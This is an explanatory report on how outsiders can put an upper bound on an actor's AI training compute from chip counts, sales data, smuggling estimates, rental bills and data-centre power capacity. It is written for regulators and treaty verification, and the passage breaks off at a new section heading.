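# Bounding possible AI training compute from chip inventories and facility power capacity

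## What does it mean to bound a training run from outside?

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models such as chatbots by running very large calculations on specialised chips, and they seldom publish how large those calculations were. But chips, buildings and power connections leave traces that outsiders, such as governments or research groups, can count to work out the largest calculation the owner could have performed. This upper limit, called a capacity bound, is the most training compute an actor could use on one run, given its chips, power, network and time. The actor may be a company, a state, or a group of companies or states pooling their machines.

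A training run is the computation that produces one model. A model consists of numbers called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples (mostly text), compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The long first phase, called pretraining, uses a huge general dataset. Shorter phases usually follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

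Whether those later phases belong to "the run" is a matter of convention. The public database of models behind *Estimation*, by Epoch AI (a research organisation that tracks computing trends), has a separate column for fine-tuning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, counts any process that optimises the parameters, including reinforcement learning. The choice affects a capacity bound less than most figures, because there is a limit to how much arithmetic a chip can do in ninety days, whatever the arithmetic is for. The bounds below cover pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

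Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is a rate measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. Data sheets and Epoch AI both count that instruction as two FLOP, so counting it as one gives half the usual figure.

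Training a language model takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word): two to run the model forwards and four to work out the corrections to its parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses this rule to estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. But the rule requires the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which many developers treat as trade secrets. An outsider without these figures has to start from the hardware.

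Several kinds of outsider want such a bound. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider takes on extra duties, so regulators have a reason to ask who could have exceeded that threshold without disclosing it. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*), and the officials who decide how many chips to allow need some idea of how large a run those chips would support. Proposed treaties that limit training compute create a similar need. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. States have motives to cheat on such a deal, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024)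 assumes that each side will want evidence rather than rely on goodwill. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) goes further and calls for monitoring capacity itself wherever there is enough of it to break an agreement.

### The formula and an example

The calculation has four factors:

**Largest run (FLOP) = number of chips × rated speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × seconds of running**

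The rated speed is the theoretical peak on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run turns into useful training arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large distributed runs at 30–50%. Erben and colleagues use the same four factors to measure the compute of a completed run, with inputs from the developer's logs. An outsider can get a bound by replacing the chips and days the run used with the chips and days that were available.

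Suppose an actor has 100,000 H100s. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and it is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic.

- 100,000 chips × 989×10^12 FLOP/s gives 9.89×10^19 FLOP/s for the whole stock.
- At 40% utilisation, 3.96×10^19 FLOP/s of that is useful training arithmetic.
- Ninety days contain 7.78 million seconds.
- The product is about 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

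That is about thirty times the EU threshold and eight times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It is also a realistic size. xAI had 100,000 H100s running at its Memphis site in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. By March 2025 the same system, Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW), according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP.

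The errors multiply because the factors do. If an outsider overestimates one factor by 20%, the result is 20% too high, which is tolerable, but overestimating all four by 50% inflates the result by a factor of about five.

The first factor in the formula is the number of chips that can work on the run at the same time. It can't exceed the smallest of three numbers: how many chips the actor has, how many its sites can power, and how many its network can join into one computation. Colossus needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling (300 MW divided by 200,000 chips). At that rate, if the actor in the example has only 75 MW, it can run only 50,000 of its 100,000 chips, and the bound falls to 1.5×10^26 FLOP.

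The network can limit a training run much more tightly than that. Chips in a training run must continually exchange results over the interconnect (the links that carry data between them), so slow links slow the run. Scher and Thiergart propose using this limit deliberately, with groups of 128 chips that have fast links inside the group and external links with enough bandwidth for a chatbot's answers but far too little for efficient joint training. If the restriction held completely, the largest run with the example's other values would be about 4×10^23 FLOP, even if the actor owned a thousand such groups.

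An outsider needs only one of the three limits to get a valid bound, since the true figure can't exceed any of them. Someone who knows only the power supply gets a looser bound than someone who also knows the chip count and the network.

### Bounds, estimates and forecasts

The formula serves three different purposes in the literature, and the inputs differ each time.

An analyst calculating an upper bound sets every uncertain factor as high as it could credibly go, and claims only that the run was no larger than the result. A best estimate instead uses the most likely value of each factor, so it may be too high or too low. For example, Epoch AI estimated that ImageGPT, an early image model, took 8.1×10^21 FLOP to train. Its developers had disclosed about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100 but not the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, along with 30% utilisation.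 Epoch AI's database lists a margin of error for each such figure, which is a factor of 3 either way where the details are well documented, 10 where they are less so, and about 31 where the estimate is speculative. GPT-4, whose hardware and training duration are known only through second-hand reports, is in the speculative group.

A forecast extrapolates a trend to training runs that nobody has performed yet. Epoch AI, for example, projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Even if such a forecast is accurate for the industry, a regulator can't use it to find out what a particular company has already trained.

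By this standard, the 100,000-chip example is not strictly an upper bound. It assumes 40% of rated speed for ninety days, which are ordinary values, and an actor with a strong reason to do so might beat both. Full rated speed for a whole year would give 3.1×10^27 FLOP, ten times as much. No real run comes near full rated speed, so that number is safe as a bound but too high. The highest achievable figure is somewhere between the two, and placing it requires a judgement about how far a determined actor could depart from normal practice. Many published "maximum" runs use ordinary values, so they estimate what the hardware would comfortably support, and a reader has to check the inputs to identify them.

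### What a bound can rule out

A capacity bound can rule out a training run but can't show that one took place. An actor with capacity for less than 10^27 FLOP can't have performed a run of that size. An actor with enough capacity may instead have used its chips to answer users' questions, run hundreds of small experiments, or train ten modest models, or the chips may have sat idle until an electrical transformer arrived.

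According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in regulation, a provider that knows what hardware a customer rented and for how long can tell whether a training run above a given size was possible, which may justify a closer investigation. Erben and colleagues likewise describe the compute available to a cloud customer as only an upper bound on the size of its training run.

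Missing chips is likewise a much more serious error than counting chips that do not exist. An overcount makes the bound too high, so it rules out less. If the analyst misses a second site, or a cluster rented abroad under another name, the bound comes out too low and may lead the analyst to conclude that a run was impossible when it in fact took place. A claim of impossibility therefore depends on the inventory being complete.

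An upper bound on training compute should also allow generous time for the run. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation takes about 32,500 H100s, but 10,000 H100s at the same utilisation would reach it in just under ten months. An inspector who assumed a 90-day run could therefore wrongly conclude that an actor with 10,000 H100s was well short.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on this reasoning. It would leave clusters equivalent to 16 or fewer H100s unmonitored, on the grounds that an illegally large run would be infeasibly slow on so little hardware. This mostly holds for the limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take two years to reach at their full rated 16-bit speed and five years at 40% of it. It doesn't hold for the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which runs need approval. The same cluster could pass that threshold in about 18 days at 40% speed, so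 ensuring compliance there requires something other than the bound.

### Where the method came from

This arithmetic was used to estimate training compute before it was used to detect violations. OpenAI's article "AI and Compute" estimated the training compute of milestone systems from the chips used, the training time and an assumed utilisation of 33%. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* credits that article as the main basis for the methods now in common use. Work on computing power as a policy tool developed over the same period, with Tim Hwang among the early contributors.

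Shavit (2023) combined the two strands in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from Google's DeepMind). The paper proposes a way for governments to check each other's compliance with rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records that let inspectors match each fingerprint to a declared run, and governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors would check only a sample of chips. The sample size depends on the smallest number of chips that could carry out a forbidden run, which is *H*/(*aT*), where *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, and *T* is the length of the run in days.

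This is the core formula solved for the number of chips. Shavit set utilisation at 100% because a verifier should not assume that a cheat is inefficient. At that rate, ten H100s could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in a year, and a projected run of 1.27×10^26 FLOP would need about 4,000 over the same period. Shavit also conceded that hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features were already in circulation, and that together they limited how small a run the scheme could reliably detect.

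Later, *Governing Through the Cloud* introduced the term "compute accounting" for measuring how much compute a customer consumes. Scher and Thiergart apply the term to data centres that would document their chips' activities to show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. By July 2025, the European Commission (2025) had included the hardware calculation, which it calls a "hardware-based approach", in the annex on training compute to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models.

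### Adding up different chips

Few actors own only H100s, so analysts add up mixed inventories of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and others by converting each chip into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues instead define the unit by the H100's 16-bit rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

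The choice of number format usually makes little difference to a count of H100-equivalents, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of most chips, including the H100. It matters when one chip has a fast format that the other lacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, unlike the H100, can compute in 4-bit numbers, and the think tank IFP notes that they look substantially more powerful than the H100's generation on 4-bit performance. Suppose a chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits and doubles its speed at 4 bits. Then 100,000 of these chips are 230,000 H100-equivalents when compared at 8 bits, but 460,000 when compared at each chip's fastest format. Using the fastest format therefore doubles the bound, even though the extra speed doesn't help a developer who cannot train in 4-bit arithmetic.

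Two mistakes are common when converting a stock of H100-equivalents into a compute bound. The first is using a speed that doesn't match the run's number format. The stock should be multiplied by 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit training and by roughly twice that for 8-bit. The second is using the "sparse" speed that data sheets often advertise, which assumes that half the parameters in each small block are zero. This speed is double the dense speed, so using it by mistake doubles the bound.

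Even with the right format, an H100-equivalent compares only chips' rated speeds, not their memory or the links between them, which also affect how well a large run goes. Scher and colleagues think these matter less overall than operations per second. Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy, though it uses the unit throughout its sales data.

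## How many AI chips can an actor draw on?

No AI company publishes a full inventory of its chips, so outsiders estimate the number from financial accounts, component supplies, customs records and contracts. The most complete public estimate is Epoch AI's chip sales data, measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). It covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power.

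### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each model it sold. To estimate those numbers, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue from chips and servers, leaving out networking equipment and a few per cent for software and cloud services. It splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors each quarter. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price, which it derives from press reports and analysts' estimates.

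The split gives about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 for the H100 and its successor, the H200, which belong to the Hopper generation. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. The price is the least reliable input, partly because large buyers get discounts and partly because some of the revenue comes from complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip overstates the number of chips.

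In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. That is good for an outside estimate, but the Blackwell error matters more for a capacity bound because each Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e. The undercounted Blackwell chips amount to about 1.2 million H100e, and the overcounted Hopper chips offset only 0.3 million of that.

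Other companies disclose less. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which has them made and sells them to Google. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of TPUs by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by a price per chip, calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a company statement about one chip model, Trainium2, and it has the least confidence in these figures. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' volume estimates. In most of the dataset's 90% ranges, the top is about twice the bottom.

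Epoch AI leaves out gaming chips, which some AI developers use. This makes the total too low, which is the more dangerous error for an upper bound. The model also sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia data-centre chip, to zero, but it counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue, so that revenue is still included in the total.

### Packaging and memory supply

The supply of memory and packaging also limits chip production. An AI chip consists of one or more processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a factory joins in a step called advanced packaging. Dividing the supply of either memory or packaging by the amount each chip needs gives the maximum number of chips that could be made.

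The number of chips that a given supply of high-bandwidth memory can support depends on which chips the factories are making. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory and an H200 has 141, although the two have the same rated speed. A supply of 100 million gigabytes would be enough for 1.25 million H100s but only about 710,000 H200s. An estimate based on the memory supply alone, without the product mix, can be wrong by about 75%.

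Epoch AI estimates the wafers, packaging and memory that go into AI chips from its own figures for chip sales. Any error in the sales figures carries over, so the component estimates are not an independent count. Comparison with outside analysts is better evidence, and Epoch AI finds that its annual totals agree with several of their estimates, including those of JP Morgan and TrendForce. Component supply is most useful for a company like Huawei, whose chip revenue and prices are hard to observe.

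### What customs records miss

Sales figures show how many chips exist, and customs records help show which country they went to. Using such records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips.

Customs categories are much too broad to count AI chips directly. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses one code for processors as a stand-in for AI chips and another for servers. World imports under the processor code came to $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's total revenue from AI chips and servers was $38.9 billion over roughly the same period, so most of those imports must have been something else. World Trade Atlas (2026) also warns that such codes include all chips, computers and parts.

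Chips also drop out of view in several ways:

- Most AI chips travel inside complete servers. These fall under the server code, and the declared value includes memory, cases and power supplies, so it gives only a rough idea of the number of chips.
- A country can import servers and then re-export them. The original import record still places them in the first country.
- A smuggler can declare the wrong product, value or destination.

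Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can expose some chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as consistent with smuggling. The gap is not proof, because the customs code also covers ordinary servers and trading partners' records often disagree for innocent reasons.

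### Purchases, contracts and rental bills

Buyers sometimes disclose their own hardware, and companies that sell shares to the public have to describe large commitments. These statements can be accurate to within a few per cent, but they usually cover one site or one date. Rental bills are more general. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses them to estimate how many chips Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had at the end of 2024:

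- Press reports put Anthropic's spending on rented computing at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Drawing a growth curve through both totals gives a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the turn of the year.
- Renting one H100e cost about $1.95 an hour, or $17,100 for a full year.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 209,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000.

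The range is again a factor of two, mostly because the hourly price and the growth curve are both guesses.

Announced contracts are weaker evidence of how much computing capacity an actor rents than actual payments are. Meta agreed to pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, which averages about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at most $800 million a year in early 2026, because most of the hardware was not yet available. An estimate based on the contract's annual average would therefore have overstated the capacity Meta was renting from CoreWeave by a factor of about three or more.

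### The world total and its growth

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Nvidia accounted for more than 13 million of them. Assuming chips go into service one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million were running.

Emberson (2026), in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total stock of AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. A summary of that analysis, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, instead measured the chips sold each quarter and found that this amount had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that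 quarterly sales were growing by a factor of roughly six a year in 2023, so the 3.3 figure includes a surge that has since ended.

The two growth rates give very different estimates for the end of 2026. Starting from 20 million H100e, growth of 3.3 times a year gives 66 million. The slower rate gives about 49 million, assuming that designers sold 4 million in the last quarter of 2025 (the difference between the 20 million sold and the 16 million running) and that sales then grew at that rate. Both figures are extrapolations, but 49 million is the better guess. Sales of one chip family suggest that the growth is continuing. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

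### Chips sold and chips running

A sales total overstates what an actor can use on a given day. Nvidia and Broadcom record revenue when they deliver the hardware, and the recipient may be a company that builds servers rather than the final owner. Someone then has to assemble, transport and install the servers and connect them to power. CoreWeave has said that installation used to take about three months and that it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Problems with a new product can add much longer delays. Many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which use Blackwell chips, waited months in early 2025 because the racks overheated.

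Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after an actor buys them. The number of running chips is then the total the actor had bought by one delay earlier, so the faster the stock grows, the smaller the share that is running. If the stock grows 3.3 times a year, 74% of it is running with a one-quarter delay and 55% with a two-quarter delay.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 4.25 to 5.85 million. After adjusting for installation delay, the estimate of running capacity is about 3.4 million H100e, almost a third lower. The range widens to 2.6 to 4.6 million because there is little direct evidence on how long installation takes. Applying the same delay to every chip is also a simplification. If some chips go straight into service and others wait a year in storage, using the average delay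 underestimates the running stock, because the quickly installed chips come from the latest and largest batches.

Chip retirement matters less for now. Epoch AI does not subtract old chips from its totals, although chips probably last only three to six years. Because the stock has grown 3.3 times a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 3% of all chips sold. Broken chips and spares also reduce the usable number. If 5% of a fleet's chips are out of order, the bound is about 5% too high.

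An analyst calculating an upper bound can safely ignore delays, retirements and breakdowns, because doing so can only make the result too high. Subtracting an average delay is riskier, since it can make the result too low. The right total depends on the date of the suspected run. A run last spring could have used only chips installed by then, but an estimate for a run next year should also include chips in storage and on order, because the owner will probably have installed them.

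### Owners and users

The companies that own most AI chips are often not the ones that train models on them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only ownership, and most leading developers rent. OpenAI would have almost no chips on a list of owners, so a bound based on that list would be lower than the compute used for any model it has trained.

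A separate dataset from Epoch AI estimates how much computing each leading developer can use, whoever owns it.

| Developer | Where its chips come from | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Allocated by Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
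| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Allocated by Meta, with a little rented | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Mostly SpaceX's Colossus sites | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

Together these five had about 6 million of the 16 million H100e then running. The range for SpaceXAI is narrow because its owner has stated how many chips each site holds. DeepMind's range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among research, advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at 46%, but thinks anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible.

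A capacity bound should start from Google's whole running fleet of 3.4 million H100e rather than DeepMind's usual share, which is less than half of that, because Google could move chips from its other businesses to one large run. How much of the fleet it could take back depends on its contracts with the cloud customers who rent part of it.

The user of rented chips can also change within months. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 in Memphis (about 280,000 H100e) and part of the newer Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. These chips appear under SpaceX in a list of owners and under Anthropic in a list of users, so anyone who combines the two lists without checking for overlap will count them twice.

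It is also unclear whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to a developer's models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI may be unable to use those chips for training. Epoch AI probably excludes them, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, roughly 10% of the total in 2025, because Anthropic pays for them.

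### From OpenAI's power to its chips

OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips as follows.

1. **Settle what the figure measures.** It could mean IT power, the electricity available to the servers, or it could also include cooling and losses. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance. Otherwise it divides by 1.1 to 1.7, the likely ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. With allowances for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's own figure, the result is about 1,950 megawatts (MW), with a range of 1,441 to 2,291.
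2. **Divide the power among chip models.** OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so the chips it added each year probably resemble what Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's sales mix from about one quarter earlier to allow for installation.
3. **Work out the number of chips.** An H100 needs 1,275 watts including its share of the server, and about 1,450 once Epoch AI has added 14% for other IT equipment. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts.
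4. **Convert to H100e.** Each Hopper chip counts as 1 and each of these Blackwell chips as 2.53.

By the end of 2025, the mix was about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, which provides roughly 945 H100e per megawatt. At 1,950 MW, that comes to 1.84 million H100e. The full model, which also includes some older and less efficient chips, gives 1.74 million.

The number of H100e an actor can run depends on the chip mix as well as the power. The same 1,950 MW would run 1.34 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper, and 2.36 million if every chip were a Blackwell. An outsider who didn't know the mix would have to use the higher figure as an upper bound.

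Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's fleet from separate evidence, its rental bills. This estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e, very close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024 it is 506,000, about a third higher than the power-based estimate of 384,000, so the close match a year later is partly luck. Both sets of figures are already old. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple.

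### China

Chinese developers get chips through legal imports, domestic production, smuggling and renting abroad, and only the legal imports leave good records. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares national capacity using Epoch AI's data on known computing clusters. It describes the Chinese figures as lower-bound estimates, so they can't be used to show that a Chinese training run was impossible.

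**Legal imports.** Between 2024 and an American ban in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export controls. At a typical price of $12,000, that was about 1.5 million chips. Each was worth about a seventh of an H100, so the total was only about 220,000 H100e, and counting chips without adjusting for performance would have greatly overstated the computing power imported.

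The United States has allowed sales of the much faster H200 to China since December 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), each chip must pass through an American testing laboratory on its way from Taiwan so that the US can collect a 25% tariff, and some researchers thought the policy could let Chinese buyers obtain just under a million chips. Far fewer have arrived, because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates about 40,000 by November 2026. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. If Beijing approved their import, they could add more than half a million H100e to the mainland's stock within weeks, so a bound on future training runs should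 include them.

**Domestic production.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei's Ascend chips have overtaken Nvidia's as China's leading source of AI computing by rated speed. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's total output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and possibly about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei may still get some, since The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes restricted memory chips being smuggled into China.

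**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate of the chips leaving legitimate supply chains with an estimate of the chips on sale inside China.

To estimate how many smuggled chips leave supply chains, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of the total, most likely about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

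To estimate the chips on sale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then added a share for buyers who bypass the sellers. This gives about 700,000 H100e (range 230,000 to 2.3 million). Both inputs come from journalists' accounts and earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

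Epoch AI then drew random values from each estimate and averaged them. It acknowledges that this makes the combined range narrower than either original range and raises the middle value. Averaging is reasonable for a best guess but risky for a bound, because the true figure may lie near the top of one of the estimates. In that case, 2.3 million is a safer ceiling than 1.6 million.

The result is close to an earlier estimate of 452,000 H100e by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because both that estimate and Epoch AI's figure for sales inside China built on CNAS's work.

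The list of known cases also depends heavily on two entries, which make up almost 90% of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 of which Nvidia could not find in an audit. Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If those chips never went to China, the list shrinks by about 40%. However, Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a single broker helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's whole list, though some may be the same chips.

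Smuggling alone thus makes China's total very uncertain. By Epoch AI's figures, legal imports and domestic production came to about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million.

Finding out who holds these chips is even harder. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia as likely routes. Grunewald describes financing documents in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, a search of AI companies' own purchases would have missed these servers.

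Comparing servers' power needs with a country's data-centre capacity sometimes helps show whether they stayed there. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, which would need over 100 MW of data-centre capacity. Grunewald points out that all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW, so it is doubtful that the servers stayed there.

A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and others. American rules generally allowed this if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude rented chips, and import records list them under the country where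 the data centre is located, such as Malaysia, so an analyst has to add them separately.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Licence applications should give US officials a better record of who rents what from the data centres that apply. Grunewald's estimate predates the rule and may overstate what Chinese developers can rent now, but it still applies to runs they completed before the rule took effect.

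## How much computing can a site's power supply support?

Chips can change hands without leaving a public record, as the Chinese cases show. But tens of thousands of chips at one site need a large power supply and a cooling plant, and satellites can photograph both. An analyst who knows a site's power can work out how many chips it could run and how much compute they could produce, without any help from the owner. This gives a bound for only one site, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each site an actor has.

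### From the power supply to FLOP/s

A data centre gets electricity from the grid, nearby generators, or both. Some of it goes to cooling, lighting and losses, and the rest is IT power, which runs the servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, a facility needs 1.4 MW for every megawatt its servers can draw.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centres, explains how to get from power to chips. For a site with a 100 MW supply and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the calculation goes like this:

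1. **Divide the supply by the PUE.** Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. At 1.4, the servers get 71 MW.
2. **Divide by the power each chip needs.** This includes the chip's share of its server and of other IT equipment. At about 2,090 watts for a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system, 71 MW runs about 34,000 chips.
3. **Multiply by the chip's speed.** Each of these chips counts as 2.53 H100e, so the site has about 86,000 H100e. That is 1.7×10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, or half as many at 16 bits.

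At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, those chips could perform a run of about 3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

Power-per-chip figures are fairly reliable for Nvidia's products, because data sheets list the power of both the chip and the whole server. For other makers' chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover everything else, a factor it takes from Nvidia's GB200 system. A Google or Huawei server may well have a different ratio, and any error in the ratio directly affects the estimated number of chips.

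Companies usually publish PUE as an average over the year, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Cooling needs more power on the hottest days, so Epoch AI uses a higher peak figure. For a Google site with a 100 MW supply, the average would leave 92 MW for servers and the peak figure 83 MW. The average is the safer choice for an upper bound because it leaves more power for servers.

An estimate of chip numbers also depends on which equipment a published power figure covers. SpaceX's share-offering filing gives the first cluster at Colossus 2, its newer site in Memphis, about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as power for the servers alone. Other IT equipment brings the figure to 239 MW, and at a PUE of 1.4 the whole facility would need about 335 MW. An analyst who mistook the 210 MW for the facility's total would calculate about 72,000 chips,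 a third fewer than the filing lists.

### What documents and images reveal

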